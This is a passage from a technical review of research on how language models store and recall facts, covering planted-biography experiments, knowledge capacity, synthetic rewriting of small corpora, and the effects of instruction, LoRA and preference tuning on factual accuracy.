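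A model may memorise a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They pretrained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half, so the fine-tuning taught the question format but not the facts being tested.

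When each person had just one biography, the model could recite it. Given the text up to a fact, it predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet after fine-tuning, it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. The researchers tried a model with 682 million parameters, 1,350 passes over the text and many fine-tuning settings, and still got almost nothing. Changing the biographies worked much better:

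| Biographies in the pretraining text | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers' accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything that came before it (the name, the birth date, the university) instead of to the name alone. A question supplies only the name, so the model cannot find the answer. The classifiers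 did better on the birth date, at 33%, because it always came directly after the name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they could read nearly every detail as soon as the name appeared.

When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only a group of "celebrities" several varied biographies each, the model also became much better at answering questions about everyone else. It had apparently learned to associate details with names in general.

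Mixing questions into the pretraining text also worked. A model trained on the biographies together with questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. In that run, questions and answers made up 80% of the entries, far more than in any ordinary corpus. Still, the result suggests that developers who now include instruction data before the end of pretraining may be making facts easier to recall, as well as teaching a format.

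These results complicate the view that tuning mainly gives a model access to knowledge it already has. Tuning recovered nearly all the facts when the pretraining text was varied enough, but almost none when it wasn't. If several tuned models level off at the same score, that may be the limit of what they can recall, and they may store many more facts that questions can't retrieve. Continued pretraining could therefore raise a closed-book score without adding new facts, by restating old ones in other words.

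The two studies seem to disagree about paraphrase, which helped much more with the biographies than with the Mars passages. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* offers batch size as an explanation. In its experiments with batches of 64 text sequences, repeating the same document helped for about 20 exposures, then the model overfitted and got worse. Paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With batches of 256, repetition did nearly as well as paraphrase on questions that required inference. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which seems to prevent overfitting much as paraphrase does. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences for the biographies, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048 for the Mars passages.

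That may well be part of the reason, but the studies also differ in what they tested. Chang and colleagues gave their model most of a sentence and measured the probability it assigned to the ending. Allen-Zhu and Li gave theirs a question containing little more than a name, which would make a fact tied to its original context hardest to retrieve.

### How many facts fit in a model

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They counted knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They generated each person's details at random from lists of known length, so the number of possible combinations is

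$$S_0 = 2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263$$

for pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. (The employer determines the work city, which therefore adds nothing.) Specifying one person takes $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits, or about 8 per fact. The amount a model has learned about an average person is

$$\text{bits learned} = \log_2 S_0 - \frac{\text{loss on the facts}}{\ln 2}$$

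The formula gives a model 0 bits if it guesses at random and all 47.6 bits if it predicts every detail with certainty. It counts only the loss on the facts themselves, so predicting phrases such as "was born on" adds nothing. The full calculation also includes bits for learning which names exist.

Models from 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. The shape of the network made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Storing each parameter with 8-bit precision did not reduce capacity, but 4-bit precision reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Writing each biography 40 different ways barely changed capacity, so varied wording makes facts easier to recall while taking up almost no extra storage.

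Other text in the corpus can matter a great deal. The researchers made up seven-eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. They kept the number of exposures to the useful biographies the same and trained for longer to make room for the rest:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter, useful text only | Bits per parameter, seven-eighths other text |
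|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 0.05 |
| 300 | – | about 0.3 |
| 600 | – | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 0.8 |

When the other text instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no damage. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography also helped: at 100 exposures, it reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by starting each page with its source's web address.

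At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A million facts of 8 bits each would need about 4 million parameters, less than 0.1% of such a model. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to have stopped the Chinese LLaMA models from learning more, unless pretraining had already filled them. Even the adapters in Chinese LLaMA, with about 6% of the parameters trainable, would have room for tens of millions of facts if they could also store 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not test. The number of exposures to each fact looks like a much tighter constraint.

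### How planted facts differ from real knowledge

These numbers come from artificial data, so they are only a rough guide to real text. Most real facts are partly predictable. Someone who works in Osaka and has a Japanese name probably went to university in Japan, so a model that has already learned about Japan has less to store, and may need fewer exposures, than one learning random pairings. But understanding a medical case report takes a lot of background knowledge, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* found gaps in that knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% on questions about the background that understanding the paper's documents requires, and 72.7% after training on textbook passages about those topics.

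Real text also contradicts itself and what a model has already learned, which the planted-fact experiments described here don't test. No other text contradicts a fact about a fictional Martian prime minister, but a new drug guideline has to replace the old one, which thousands of pages may still repeat.

The capacity experiments used small models trained only on biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* cites evidence that such models store and use facts much as large ones do. That evidence supports the explanation of why recall fails more strongly than it supports applying figures such as 100 or 1,000 exposures to large models.

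Finally, nobody can reliably count exposures to a fact in an ordinary corpus. As Su and colleagues point out, a search finds exact strings and misses the same fact stated in other words. Experiments with planted facts can measure the effect of a known number of exposures, but not how many exposures a given set of web pages provides.

### Making a small collection of documents teachable

Several groups have tried to apply these lessons to real documents by having a language model rewrite a small collection many times and then training on the rewrites. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) began with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They note that even the smallest recent corpus for continued pretraining was about 10,000 times larger.

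The EntiGraph method uses GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and concepts in a document, and then to write a new text about how each pair or group of three is related in it. After training on the resulting 455 million tokens, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about the source books without access to the books. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, while simple paraphrases soon stopped helping. Training on the synthetic text gave 80% of the improvement that the same model got from having the documents available.

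In Active Reading, by Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, the model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as arranging events on a timeline, and then applies each of them to write new training text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, use just seven fixed prompts for every document, which ask for such things as key concepts, a case study or a discussion between two readers. They also reran the EntiGraph test, which supplies the starting score in the first row below:

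| Method and test | Source text | Synthetic text | Before → after | With the documents available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, books | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.3% → 56.2% | about 60% |
| SPA, same books | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.3% → 57.0% | about 60% |
| SPA, Wikipedia passages | 200 passages, about 30,000 tokens | 120 million tokens | 31.3% → 91.3% | 91.4% |
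| SPA, questions across news articles | 609 articles | 15 million tokens | 73.2% → 88.4% | – |
| Active Reading, obscure Wikipedia facts | about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles | 4 billion words | 7.4% → 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, facts in company filings | financial disclosures | 4 billion words | 3.9% → 66.2% | 84.7% |

The figure of about 60% follows from the 80% that Yang and colleagues report. Comparisons with retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question arrives, depend on how well the model uses those documents. Active Reading nearly matched an 8-billion-parameter base model that had the right Wikipedia articles in its prompt, and slightly exceeded it when the researchers gave the generator information about the kind of test. But a tuned model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.6% with the same articles. The two approaches also work together, as Yang and colleagues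 got better results from retrieval with their further-trained model than with the original.

The gains depend on the form of the text as well as its amount. For the obscure Wikipedia facts, Lin and colleagues compared equal amounts of different kinds of text. Repeating the articles raised accuracy from 7.4% to 15.9%, paraphrases raised it to 25.7%, and synthetic questions and answers raised it to 47.9%. Practice with question formats could explain some of the gain from synthetic questions, but it can't explain the 86.9% that Tang and colleagues reached on the 200 Wikipedia passages with rephrasing alone.

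Whether all these gains are new knowledge is less clear. The original models had probably met most of the Wikipedia facts in pretraining, so some of the improvement may have come from making half-learned facts easier to recall. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* avoids this problem with 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after the model's training data ended. The main experiments presented the model with about 41 million tokens about these documents over 100 steps. In one run, the researchers resumed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with these results on multiple-choice questions:

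| Text about the new documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The above, plus "auxiliary views" | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Auxiliary views are the same content rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and an online question with an answer. All the rows with new text have the same token budget, so the model that did best never saw the original documents. Repeating the originals still worked better than auxiliary views alone when the model had to complete a sentence in nearly the original words. A 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the auxiliary views, and the advantage grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Using a stronger model to write the views made no clear difference, so the trained model was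 probably not just absorbing the other model's knowledge. The study compares kinds of training text and doesn't test retrieval.

Even here, a hundred exposures raised accuracy on stated facts by only eight points. Either the model stored little of the new material or it stored much of it in a form that the questions didn't elicit. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *RING*. They trained a separate block of parameters on about 170,000 news documents (341 million tokens), all newer than the original model's data. They then froze the parameters meant to store the facts, and used instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to reproduce a relevant passage from memory before answering. The resulting model matched or beat retrieval in accuracy and ran 3 to 19 times faster. The biography experiments suggest that this training can help only if the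 model stored the facts in a form that questions can elicit.

When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training text, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They restored accuracy by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better on factual questions than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

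### How much text would a million facts need?

These experiments supply the numbers for a rough estimate of how much text it takes to teach a set of facts:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{facts} \times \text{exposures per fact} \times \text{tokens per exposure}$$

For one million invented people and 1,000 exposures each, Allen-Zhu and Li trained for about 870,000 steps, with 192 sequences of 512 tokens per step. That is about 85 billion tokens, or 85 per biography and 14 for each of its six facts. Ordinary prose is less dense, so the table also shows the result if each exposure takes 50 tokens:

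| Exposures per fact | One million facts, 14 tokens each | One million facts, 50 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 billion tokens | 5 billion tokens |
| 1,000 | 14 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |

Even tens of billions of tokens may not be enough, because the table assumes that every token belongs to a statement of one of the million facts, and web pages mostly consist of other things. If 1% of a 30-billion-token corpus states these facts, at 14 tokens per statement, those 300 million tokens provide about 21 exposures per fact on average.

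If a large model needs only 20 well-spaced exposures, this average could be just enough, and the figures for small models may be too pessimistic. But the average is misleading because a few famous facts will appear thousands of times and most others hardly at all. The model is also most likely to have learned the famous facts in its original pretraining. A general web corpus therefore tends to repeat facts the model has already learned and to mention the others too rarely for it to learn them.

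Rewriting could supply the missing exposures, but it would require a very large amount of synthetic text. EntiGraph produced 350 synthetic tokens for each original one. At that rate, a corpus of 30 billion tokens would grow to more than 10 trillion, about seven times as many as LLaMA was pretrained on.

The effect on an exam score is smaller still. Suppose that 10% of the questions on a four-option exam depend on facts that are in the new text and that the model lacks, and that it learns a fifth of these facts. Each one turns a 25% chance of a correct answer into near certainty, so the score rises by

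$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. The model would have learned 200,000 of a million new facts, if the exam sampled them fairly, and a test with a few hundred questions would probably miss it. The similar exam scores in the Chinese experiment are thus compatible with a good deal of learning, as well as with almost none.

### Which questions improve late in pretraining

An average exam score can also hide differences in when a model learns things. Su and colleagues looked for these with eight models that differ only in the year of their web text, from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 exam questions, they measured how much the models disagreed about the question and its correct answer:

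$$\text{temporal variability} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the loss across years}}{\text{mean loss across years}}$$

A low score means that it hardly matters which year's text a model learned from. A question about how to get soap off clean dishes had a low score, while one about when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite had a high score. The score reflects how the models' predictions vary and is only an indirect sign of how steadily the web covers a subject.

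They then followed six other models through pretraining. At the earliest checkpoints, the models did about equally well on both groups of questions. By the end, they did better on the high-variability questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and exam, by 7.3 points on average after correction for guessing. Scores on those questions rose faster in the second half of training, gaining about 2 points more for every tenfold increase in tokens, but this difference was not statistically significant across the four model families.

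Part of the final gap came from the high-variability questions being slightly easier. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to 3.7 points overall, but it stayed at 6.9 points on ARC and MMLU, the exams that depend most on knowledge. Stricter adjustments left 1.4 points overall. The safest reading is that models keep improving on some kinds of knowledge late in pretraining, when their progress on other questions in the same exam has slowed, and that variation between years is a useful but imperfect way to find those kinds of knowledge.

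Gains measured per tenfold increase are also hard to extend with a short additional run. LLaMA had already trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and another 30 billion is an increase of just 2%. If accuracy were rising by 10 points for every tenfold increase, 30 billion more tokens of the same kind of text would add

$$10 \times \log_{10}\frac{1.43}{1.40} \approx 0.09 \text{ points}$$

This applies only to text that resembles the original corpus. If that corpus rarely mentioned a fact, a new one can multiply the model's exposures to it many times over. This is probably why Llama 2 improved so much on questions about Japan after training on 100 billion mostly Japanese tokens.

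## Experiments that increase the amount of instruction data

An instruction dataset is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so it states most facts once or not at all. If tuning on it adds knowledge, the model should improve mainly on test questions whose facts appear in the examples, and more examples about other things should help little. Gudibande and colleagues ran an early test of this by training open models to imitate ChatGPT.

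### Imitating ChatGPT

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports on fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The data were about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a corpus that pairs ChatGPT's answers with people's, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided the result.

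About 70% of the best model's answers were rated at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the ratings soon stopped rising with more imitation data. Ratings from GPT-4 were also roughly flat. As imitation data increased, accuracy on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval (a set of programming problems) stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised all three scores and the ratings.

The researchers also measured how closely LLaMA's style came to match ChatGPT's:

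| Measure | Untuned | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, which gives a rough upper limit for an imitator. The model had picked up ChatGPT's tone by 20 million tokens, and by 150 million it used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. Raters who respond mainly to tone and layout would have had little reason to give higher ratings after that, so the plateau in ratings is poor evidence about how much the models knew.

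### The exception: 6,000 factual questions

One kind of tuning data did raise factual accuracy. The researchers gave ChatGPT questions from the Natural Questions validation set, starting from ten, and had it write about 6,000 similar ones with answers. These are the resulting scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31:

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
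| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the synthetic questions closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. The scoring suggests that the model may have learned to give shorter answers, though it could also have gained knowledge. An answer on Natural Questions is correct only if it exactly matches a reference, so "Frank Sinatra" passes but "The song was performed by Frank Sinatra" fails. The prompt used to generate the synthetic data specified answers of just a few words. Training on the conversations would have taught the model to give longer answers, which may explain why it lowered the score.

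The amount of data also makes new knowledge an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. The usual test set has about 3,600 questions, so a gain of 5 to 7 points means roughly 180 to 250 more correct answers. The model made a single pass through the synthetic data, so it saw each fact about once, while small models in the planted-fact experiments needed a hundred or more exposures. One exposure might help the model answer a question about a fact it had half learned, but only if the synthetic questions covered the facts being tested.

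The paper reports three solved examples per prompt in its methods but zero beside the results, which leaves some doubt about what caused the gain. If there were none, the untuned models had no way to know that the test required a short answer, and practice with the format could easily explain the whole gain. If there were three, those models would already have seen the format, and some of the gain would need another explanation.

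### Flan and practice at exams

Instruction tuning raised the MMLU scores of Google's Flan models, which seems to contradict the imitation results. Their developers turned existing datasets of questions and language tasks into instructions. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the largest Flan model, Flan-PaLM, has 540 billion parameters and trained on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets, and it outperformed the untuned PaLM by 9.4% on average.

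Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned older models on multiple-choice questions and found that practice alone can produce a gain of roughly this size. Many Flan tasks are questions with short or fixed answers, so they gave PaLM similar practice. The mixture also contained worked reasoning, which can raise exam scores without adding any facts, and many factual questions, which may well have taught PaLM some new facts. An average over many tests can't separate these effects.

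A much larger set of experiments gives a better idea of how much of the effect is due to format. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten English datasets, in a total of 1,070 training runs. Three of the datasets came from the Flan collection. Tuning on 1,000 examples from a single Flan dataset generally lowered scores on most tests but raised them on Natural Questions.

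The factual part of their Flan data contains 226,575 questions, including some from the training portion of Natural Questions. A random sample of 1,000 can cover very few of the facts in a test of 3,610 other questions, so the gain on Natural Questions very probably came from learning how to answer. The same is likely true of most of the gain from the 6,000 synthetic questions.

Harada and colleagues used a version of Flan that leaves out the answer options, so their models were not trained to choose among them. This may be why Flan data did not improve their models' MMLU scores, although it had improved PaLM's.

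### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that tuning with LoRA adds no knowledge, and that full fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data damages the model's existing knowledge. They tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-1.5 models on between 1,000 and 326,000 examples.

To see what tuning had changed, the researchers checked how the base model ranked each token of a tuned model's answer, given the same text up to that point. A token was "unshifted" if it was the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it was the second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower. LoRA changed few tokens. The changes clustered in the first 5% of each sentence, on words such as "However", and more data hardly increased them. Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout the sentence.

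This shows that LoRA left most of the base model's word choices unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about facts, because correcting a fact may change too few tokens to noticeably affect the average.

Four experts also marked phrases in the answers that were false or unhelpful. About 72% of the phrases they marked in the fully tuned models' answers appeared word for word in the tuning data. When the experts looked for the source of 1,000 such phrases, they traced 87% to a tuning example about a related concept. With LoRA, the figure was 13.9% of 500 phrases. One model, asked what causes the northern lights, described where to see them, because a tuning example had covered that. Full fine-tuning had evidently stored content from the examples. The model then used it in the wrong place, which is a different failure from not learning it. (Controlled experiments have since examined why training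 on facts a model doesn't know leads to errors.)

The strongest claim in the study is that LoRA with 1,000 examples gives more factual answers than full fine-tuning with 326,000. GPT-4 Turbo rated answers to 800 prompts from 1 to 5. These are the factuality ratings for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, tuned on Alpaca, a set of ChatGPT-written examples, or Tulu, a mixture of many open datasets:

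| Tuning data | Examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 3.55 | 2.51 |
| Alpaca | 25,000 | 3.59 | 2.28 |
| Tulu | 1,000 | 3.76 | 2.57 |
| Tulu | 326,000 | 4.05 | 3.33 |

Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that more data does not help LoRA is true of Alpaca but not of Tulu, where the rating rose by 0.29. If single ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.06, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Full fine-tuning on Tulu improved the rating more, by 0.76. Adding data from a varied mixture seems to keep helping after adding data from a uniform one has stopped, though a judge without reference answers gave these ratings, and they may partly reflect better writing.

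The gap between the two methods is also less informative than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both. Harada and colleagues tested 96 combinations of settings and chose 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, a fifth of that rate, with the same batch size. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, Mistral scored 1.2 for factuality and 1.77 for clarity after full fine-tuning on 52,000 Alpaca examples, on a scale where 1 is the lowest score. Forgotten facts can't explain the low clarity score, so the training had probably damaged the model's basic ability to write.

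The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning mostly disappeared when settings were chosen separately for each method. Harada and colleagues found that the two methods produced very similar models. Full fine-tuning did better on mathematics, while LoRA did slightly better on average on open-ended questions.

They also compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 on three of the base models and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger set. Perplexity predicted improvement better than the number of examples did, and models gained most from examples they already found easy to predict. This fits the view that tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, since predictable text contains little that is new to the model. Such text may also help because it disturbs the model less. Gains on the English MMLU went along with gains on its Chinese and Japanese versions, although all the tuning data was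 in English.

### Scores after each stage of training

Developers now follow instruction tuning with preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. If these stages added knowledge, closed-book scores should rise along with instruction-following scores. Ettinger and colleagues report Olmo 3's scores after each stage. Their knowledge tests include PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. IFBench measures instruction-following the same way IFEval does.

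They test base models on a separate suite, so their stage-by-stage comparison starts after instruction tuning. For the step from a base model, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gives scores for Qwen3 14B before and after one pass through examples of written-out reasoning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) tests the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that reasons at length before answering:

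| Model | Stage | Knowledge test | Instruction-following test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base → tuned on reasoning examples | MMLU-Pro: 61.8 → 69.3 | IFEval: 64.2 → 54.3 | *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Instruction → preference tuning | MMLU: 76.9 → 79.1 | IFEval: 81.9 → 77.3 | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Instruction → preference tuning | PopQA: 23.7 → 28.5 | IFBench: 29.7 → 36.3 | Ettinger and colleagues |
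| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Preference tuning → reinforcement learning | PopQA: 28.5 → 25.0 | IFBench: 36.3 → 39.7 | Ettinger and colleagues |

The two kinds of score moved in opposite directions in three of the four rows. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, instruction-following rose by ten points over the two stages, while recall of facts rose by almost five points and then lost most of that gain. Each stage probably changed how readily the model gave a definite answer, or how it phrased one, since it is unlikely to have learned hundreds of obscure facts from preference pairs and then forgotten them.

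Preference tuning on its own changes MMLU scores very little. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares eight preference datasets on the same instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model scored 60.6 on MMLU before preference tuning and between 60.6 and 61.9 afterward. Its score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, rose by 1.6 to 9.6 points, but a model can improve on that benchmark by becoming more sceptical of popular claims, without learning anything new.

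MMLU is also a less direct measure of stored facts now that models reason before answering. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 86.4 on MMLU and 30.9 on PopQA, while the older OLMo 2 Instruct of the same size scores 77.1 and 37.2. The newer model apparently recalls fewer obscure facts but works out more exam answers. Its pretraining data was different too, so the stages after pretraining may not have caused either change. Qwen3's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose after it trained on reasoning examples, probably also because it could work out more of the answers.

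### Lost abilities and the learning rate

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points after tuning on specialised data. In one case, tuning raised the share of correct mathematical answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found that tuning on a series of tasks cut the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks at once still lowered the score by 14.3 points, so the order of the tasks was not the main cause.

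*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced such losses while the model learned its new subject about as well. Some loss remained in certain cases.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, took more detailed measurements of the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on its earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, the settings that were best for chemistry alone gained only 2.2 points more than settings that balanced the two goals, and lost 7.1 points more on other abilities.

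Questions from the US bar exam were harder to learn without losing performance elsewhere. The balanced choice gained 23.3 points on these questions but lost 9.9 elsewhere. With the loss limited to 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. The bar exam may require more knowledge that the model lacked, but the experiment did not test this.

Most of the decline came in tests where the model has to write something, such as a program or a mathematical solution. Results on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which the researchers scored from fixed options, stayed comparatively stable. The model therefore probably still had the facts but had become worse at producing usable answers. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing this directly by asking the same questions in multiple-choice form. The fall in MMLU-Pro is harder to explain this way, although its questions require a good deal of reasoning as well as facts.

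A lower learning rate doesn't always help. In the Qwen3 experiment, one pass reduced the IFEval score from 64.2 to 54.3 at a rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5 at 0.00001. The lower rate also gave a smaller gain in mathematics. A short run at a low rate may disrupt a model's old style of reasoning before the model has learned the new one.

The right learning rate also depends on the base model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, at a fixed learning rate, tuning does more damage to models pretrained on more tokens, measured by perplexity on ordinary web text. Tuning every model at the same rate can therefore harm the models with more pretraining more than the others and make them all look more alike. This effect was probably small in the Chinese LLaMA experiment, because even the largest amount of extra text was only about 7% of the original pretraining.

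### Which gains follow the base model

The clearest way to compare the base model with the amount of instruction data is to change each separately. In the ratings from Ghosh and colleagues, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 4.25 for factuality after LoRA tuning on 1,000 Tulu examples. The 13-billion-parameter version reached only 4.05 with 326,000. A model about five times larger did more for factuality than 326 times as much data. (Their results should be used with some care, because they list identical scores for these two model sizes after tuning on 52,000 medical examples, which looks like a copying error.)

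The Natural Questions scores also fit this pattern. LLaMA 13B was 3 points ahead of LLaMA 7B before tuning and 5 points ahead after either kind of tuning, which raised or lowered both models' scores by similar amounts. Harada and colleagues measured the probability that 757 tuned models assigned to the text of 1,950 test questions, then mapped the models by similarity. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by tuning data.

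A modern version of the imitation experiment shows where the original conclusion needs correcting. DeepSeek tuned Qwen2.5 32B on answers from its much larger reasoning model, R1. Ettinger and colleagues tested the result alongside Qwen's own instruction-tuned version:

| Test | Qwen's version | Tuned on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| MMLU | 84.6 | 88.0 |
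| PopQA | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench | 36.7 | 23.8 |

Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation did not improve problem-solving, but imitation can improve it when the examples spell out the reasoning. However, tuning on the answers of a much larger model did not improve recall of obscure facts, even though the MMLU score rose by 3.4 points.

The useful amount of instruction data thus varies widely by ability. Tone and short-answer format require little data and soon stop improving. Reasoning can keep improving with more data and better teachers. Recall of facts depends mostly on the base model, unless the tuning examples state those facts. Fluency can require much more data when the base model barely knows the language, which helps explain why LLaMA gained so much from 950,000 Chinese instructions.

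## Controlled experiments that teach facts through fine-tuning

Ordinary instruction data mentions facts only in passing, so it is hard to tell what a model learned from it. Some researchers have instead built tuning sets around chosen facts, then tested the model on those facts and on facts it had learned earlier. The model may learn a new fact, lose an old one, or keep an old one but stop producing it when asked.

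### Teaching a tone and teaching the news

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for two very different purposes. To teach tone, they rewrote chatbot conversations about food, films and similar subjects in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate model on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another model then read all ten models' answers to the same new prompt and had to match each answer to its tone. It got 96.3% right, compared with the 10% expected from random matching.

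Researchers trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, which its original training data didn't cover. One article reported a heat index of 53 °C in a Philippine town that April. After 40 passes through the articles, the model correctly answered only 11% of questions about such facts.

This result isn't strong evidence that tuning changes only style, because the two tasks differ in more than whether they teach style or facts. Every conversation in the tone data demonstrated the same tone, in the same format as the test, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers, and the test asked about them in a different format.

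To separate these factors, the researchers trained about 700 models and gave each one six tests, for roughly 4,000 results in all:

| What they varied | Options | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 | Accuracy fell as the number grew, even with proportionally more training text |
| Kind of fact | Numbers, categories, emotions | Numbers were the hardest, and emotions were at least as easy as categories |
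| Subject | Real, fictional, or a persona for the model to adopt | Little difference |
| Training format | Questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, articles, worked reasoning | Questions and answers worked best on most tests, and articles worked poorly |
| Test | Direct, conversational or role-play questions, two kinds of gap in an article, reasoning problems | Accuracy was higher when the test resembled the training format, and generally low on reasoning |

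Every format had about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. The researchers kept only test questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts when its prompt included the relevant information, so the questions were not too hard.

Training on questions and answers worked better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. The researchers cannot fully explain this. Part of the reason may be that a short answer links a fact directly to the name in the question, while an article surrounds it with other details, as did the planted biographies that models could recite but not use. The fact also makes up a larger share of the loss for a short answer than for an article.

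Wrong numbers were usually about the right size. One model, asked how many people had donated to a campaign, answered 912 instead of 578. It had apparently learned what kind of number to give but not the number itself.

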